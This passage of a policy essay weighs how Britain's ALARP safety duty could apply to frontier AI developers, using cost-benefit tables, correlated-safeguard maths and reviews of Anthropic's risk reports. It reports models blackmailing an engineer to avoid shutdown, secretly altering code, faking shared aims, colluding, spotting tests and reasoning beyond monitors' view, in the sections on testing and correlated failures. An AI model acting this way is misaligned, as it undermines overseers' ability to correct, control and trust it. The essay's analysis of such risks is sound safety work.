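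Copying rivals helps much less where no company has a good answer. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, and every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. xAI specified a level of harm from misuse of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But no company combined a severity with a probability or described a process for choosing its tolerance. Google DeepMind called its misalignment thresholds exploratory and expressly declined to attach acceptance criteria to them.

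A standard that competitors set for themselves can also get weaker. Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. HSE would not treat a competitor's failure as good practice. xAI dropped the specific capability thresholds in its draft framework from the final version. By then, its Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests.

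These scores measure written promises, not conduct, and some are out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, but Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. The researchers work for SaferAI, which also helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. A low score may sometimes reflect legal caution, since a Californian law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework. Companies therefore have a reason to promise little, which makes their frameworks a poor guide to what is practicable.

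### Which measures could the developer refuse?

Suppose the developer has adopted every safeguard its competitors use. It then lists the further measures it could take and estimates how much of the remaining risk each would remove. The figures in this example are invented.

| Further measure | Risk removed | Value of benefit | Cost | Cost divided by benefit | Result at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
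| More alignment training | 10% | £20 million | £15 million | 0.75 | Adopt |
| Only vetted users get the most dangerous abilities | 30% | £60 million | £100 million | 1.7 | Adopt |
| A month of extra testing, with time to fix faults | 5% | £10 million | £40 million | 4 | Adopt |
| Security against skilled criminals | 15% | £30 million | £150 million | 5 | Adopt |
| Security against the most capable states | 25% | £50 million | £2 billion | 40 | Refuse |
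| Six months' delay | 25% | £50 million | £3 billion | 60 | Refuse |

The developer has to adopt four of the six measures, including three that cost more than their benefits are worth. If each measure removes its share of the risk left by the others, the four together cut the risk roughly in half, to about 1 in 20,000. Testing is required only because the developer has set aside time to fix the problems found.

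The developer also has to explain why it refused two measures. It can say that security against the most capable states would cost 40 times its benefit, so it adopted a cheaper version, and that a six-month delay would cost 60 times its benefit. Both answers depend on the estimate of 1 in 10,000. If the true risk were four times higher, the ratio for the stronger security would fall to 10 and the developer could no longer refuse it. If the risk were six times higher, it could no longer refuse the delay either. Estimates for chemical works can be wrong by a factor of ten, and nobody expects estimates for AI to be better.

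An equal error in the other direction would excuse the developer from every measure except the alignment training, which is worth doing at any of these levels of risk. With evidence this weak, HSE's precautionary approach would require the developer to do more than calculate. The developer might look for a cheaper form of the stronger security, or introduce it in stages, and record why it went no further.

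### Who pays for a delay

Most of the £3 billion cost of the delay is lost revenue, which the developer could probably count in full under HSE's rules. But if most of its customers bought a rival's model for six months, the rival would gain much of what the developer lost. If the loss to society as a whole were only £400 million, the ratio would fall to 8 and the developer would have to wait.

If customers, including malicious ones, switch to a rival model with similar abilities and safeguards, the delay might remove only 5% of the risk instead of 25%. The benefit then falls to £10 million, the ratio of cost to benefit rises to 40, and the developer may go ahead without the delay. A chemical company rarely faces this problem, because closing its plant for a month does not expose the same village to a competitor's plant.

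A delay also harms some people and benefits others. Investors lose income and customers wait for the model, while the people who become safer include millions who will never use it. The cost test adds these effects together, and an analyst can reach either answer by choosing whose losses to count. A regulator could reduce this problem by applying the same requirement to every developer at once, because no developer would then gain by going first. An individual company can't do this, which is a good reason not to let its own ALARP case decide whether to delay.

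Withholding a model from the public does not reduce the risk from the developer's own use of it. A company that delayed a release but kept using the model to write its code could claim only that the delay reduced the risk of misuse by outsiders.

### Measuring what a safeguard achieves

The share of risk removed is the weakest column in the table, but analysts can fill it in properly for a narrower kind of AI. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include HSE staff, examines software that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. In a test on 246 images, the software passed as sound 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 with tiny gas pores, but it missed none of the 60 in which the metal had not fully joined.

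Di Francesco and colleagues define the risk of using a model as the average cost of acting on its answers:

risk = sum of (probability of each answer × cost of acting on it)

The calculation treats each type of defect separately and compares three ways of working. An inspector could examine every image, at £350 each, the software could examine them all, or the software could pass its most serious findings to the inspector. The best choice depended on how common defects were. If cracks were the only defect, combining the software and the inspector was best when more than 87.2% of the welds were sound. The calculation also counts the risk of existing practice, so the software only has to be better than the alternative at its price, even if it is imperfect.

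None of the information used in the weld study is available for a frontier model. Each weld was either sound or had one of three defects, someone could find out which, and the analysts could put a price on a leak or a rupture. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a general-purpose model might fail, or a set of known catastrophes on which to test it.

Developers measure safeguards by how models behave in tests, and a good result can mislead them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas at first reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to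 about 3%, and with more data to about 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so a developer preparing an ALARP case would be wrong to conclude that this training removed 95% of the problem. It also made the test less useful as a warning, because a good score was no longer strong evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. They got the same test result with about a twenty-eighth as much data by training on quite different examples, in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma. The model trained this way also did better in a broader assessment. Both kinds of training do equally well on the original test, so the developer could not use it to choose between them.

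Details that an inspector might overlook made a large difference. When preparing the advice examples, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Misbehaviour was about 1% with that step and 19% without it. Saying only that "the company carried out further alignment training" would therefore be almost useless as a statement of good practice.

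Tests also have to cover behaviour that nobody had looked for. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues added four kinds of failure to those researchers already knew about, including models secretly changing code and helping users commit fraud. All of these occurred in simulations. A developer would have had to revise the list of hazards at the start of its demonstration each time.

### The case for steady reduction

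ALARP does not require the developer to prove its model safe, which these difficulties would make impossible. The duty suits a field with many imperfect techniques because the developer always has a next step to consider and does not need to wait for a complete solution. If researchers find that a small set of advice examples works better than a large set of imitation tests, a developer could hardly justify refusing the smaller set, since it is also cheaper.

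The cost of alignment work may fall quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The agents proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single chip, and kept improving them. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had not used and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic cautions that the study did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model would go through.

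If the price of such work falls, as it did for the £5 million sensor, a developer that could once refuse the work as too expensive might soon have to do it. A fixed list of approved safeguards would take longer to reflect the lower price.

Some companies already set themselves deadlines for improving their safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to build an internal system that would find ways past its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished in October, almost three months early. ALARP is meant to produce this kind of progress, but Anthropic chose the goal itself and can modify its goals. A developer under the duty would have to explain why it had not chosen a harder goal.

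### Safeguards that fail together

The main objection is that a growing pile of safeguards may reduce the risk much less than it appears to. Three independent safeguards that each miss one dangerous event in ten let only one in 1,000 past all of them. But suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats all three. That cause alone lets through one event in 100 (1/10 × 1/10). A simple formula gives the total:

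chance that all fail ≈ (s × p) + ((1 − s) × p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance that one safeguard fails, s is the share of its failures that are common to all the safeguards, and n is the number of safeguards.

| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
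| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |

The chance never falls below 1 in 100, however many safeguards the developer adds. If the developer in the invented release had assumed three independent safeguards, its estimate of 1 in 10,000 should have been about 1 in 1,000. The model would then have been over the limit, and the developer would not have begun the ALARP demonstration.

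Assuming that safeguards fail independently also leads a developer to spend money on the wrong measures. If a tenth of failures are shared, adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind lowers the chance of total failure from 1.07% to 1.01%. Halving the proportion of shared failures lowers it to 0.59%, an improvement about seven times as large. A developer who assumed independence would see no value in reducing shared failures and would reject the measure whatever it cost.

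The extent to which AI safeguards fail in the same ways is unknown, but Dung and Mai (2025) made a first attempt to find out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They considered whether each of seven alignment techniques might fail under seven conditions. A technique might reduce performance so much that developers won't use it, or a model might pretend to share its developer's aims. AI systems might collude, or their abilities might grow suddenly. Narrow training might cause broader misbehaviour, or people might find a model's work as hard to check as to produce. Finally, a model might draw dangerous lessons from its alignment training when it meets a new situation.

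| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it might fail, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates them against written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers adjust how the model represents ideas such as honesty | 2 |
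| Iterated amplification | People divide hard tasks into parts that weaker AIs can do | 2 or 4 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |

Iterated amplification has two figures because Dung and Mai's text and table disagree about it, but the pattern is clear without it. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the cheapest to add to current models, and all five conditions that threaten human feedback also threaten the other two. A developer that used all three would therefore have much less protection than three independent safeguards would provide.

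Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Two techniques that share a weakness do not necessarily fail at the same time, so the table cannot give the value of s. The table also leaves out monitoring, testing and security, which may fail for different reasons. But six of the seven techniques depend on the model applying its training safely in new situations, and there is some evidence on this point.

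The evidence on how well alignment training generalizes is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over well. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate in one test from 65% to 19%, although neither resembled the test. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) summarized Anthropic's experience less favourably in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

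Lindsey also reported that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning may miss more. More capable models could therefore weaken several safeguards in the same year, because human raters would also find their answers harder to judge.

ALARP could increase the risk that a developer's safeguards all fail together. Dung and Mai think the techniques with the fewest weaknesses, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, would reduce performance the most. A developer could reject them by arguing that this loss is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, and instead adopt several techniques that reduce performance less but share the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. These two reduce performance less and together cover every failure condition except dangerous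 generalisation, though nobody has shown that debate works in a frontier model.

Nuclear regulators dealt with the same temptation by requiring different kinds of backup and refusing to accept very high reliability claims for any one system. An AI regulator could similarly count a group of similar alignment techniques as one safeguard until the developer produced evidence that they fail independently. This would lower the benefit a developer could claim for adding another cheap, similar technique and raise the benefit it could claim for an expensive one that works differently, making the cost test more likely to favour the different technique.

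### What companies publish now

Anthropic's risk reports come closest to this demonstration. The company's *Alignment Risk Update*, published in April 2026, covers a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, with sections on the threat, the training and the model's relevant abilities. Its 186-page *Risk Report*, published in August, covers misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

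In the August report, Anthropic concludes that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", and gives four arguments. Experience with earlier models and the company's assessment of how current models behave each make it "unlikely". Experience with adversarially designed training and a review of the training the company used each make it "somewhat unlikely". None of the four arguments is as strong as the conclusion, so the conclusion depends on the arguments not all failing for the same reason. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could undermine more than one of the arguments at once.

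Anthropic also found that its filters for biological weapons had been off for 11 months, in 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company downgraded its February verdict as a result. Like the Nimrod safety case, the February assessment had relied on a safeguard with a gap in it. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, which limits the danger, and Anthropic disclosed the gap itself. But the gap went unnoticed for a long time, and an ALARP case would need regular checks that each safeguard was switched on.

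*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before. Models now score so highly on the company's best tests that those tests can no longer measure their progress.

Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to review parts of its Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a lighter review, based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could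 have vetoed its publication but did not, and removed nothing from it.

Reviews like these give outsiders a better reason to trust a rating than the company's word alone, though the reviewers have a more limited role than an inspector. METR could say that it disagreed about the threshold, but it could not require a further safeguard or stop a release. A reviewer can also agree that a risk is low without assessing whether the company could reasonably have made it lower.

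### Does the 1974 Act already apply?

British law may already require part of this. HSE set out its position on AI in January 2026, according to HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). HSE says the law applies to any technology because it sets goals instead of prescribing methods. Anyone whose use of AI affects health and safety at work must assess the risk, including from cyber security threats, and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE hopes AI risk will eventually be "no longer novel" and that companies will manage it like any other risk.

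This puts the duty mainly on employers who use AI, but the Act also covers suppliers. In a written answer republished by Parallel Parliament, the government said that section 6 applies to AI and machine learning software supplied for use at work. The Act does not specify any tests, so the supplier has to devise ones that are good enough to show the product is safe. Section 6 would clearly cover a developer whose model controls machinery in a British warehouse. It would not help much against a criminal using a chatbot at home, because it is about products used at work.

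Section 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* protects anyone whom an employer's business may put at risk. HSE describes whoever creates the risk as the person responsible, and the Science Museum case established that a possible danger counts as a risk. If a model being tested at Google DeepMind's London headquarters escaped and disrupted a hospital's computers, a prosecutor could easily argue that the company's work had exposed patients to a risk.

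The argument is harder to make for the dangers that most worry people. The Act applies in Great Britain, while many frontier models are trained and run in other countries. If a criminal misused a model, the developer would say that the criminal created the risk. It would also say that the chance of a catastrophe was too speculative to be a material risk, though its own published risk report might make that hard to argue. HSE's statement does not mention section 3 or the developers of general-purpose models. HSE plans to publish guidance in 2026/27 on how the law applies to AI, which could settle some of these questions.

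If a case did reach court and the prosecution proved a material risk, section 40 would require the developer to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. It would need to produce its list of further measures, with the date it rejected each one and the reasons it gave at the time.
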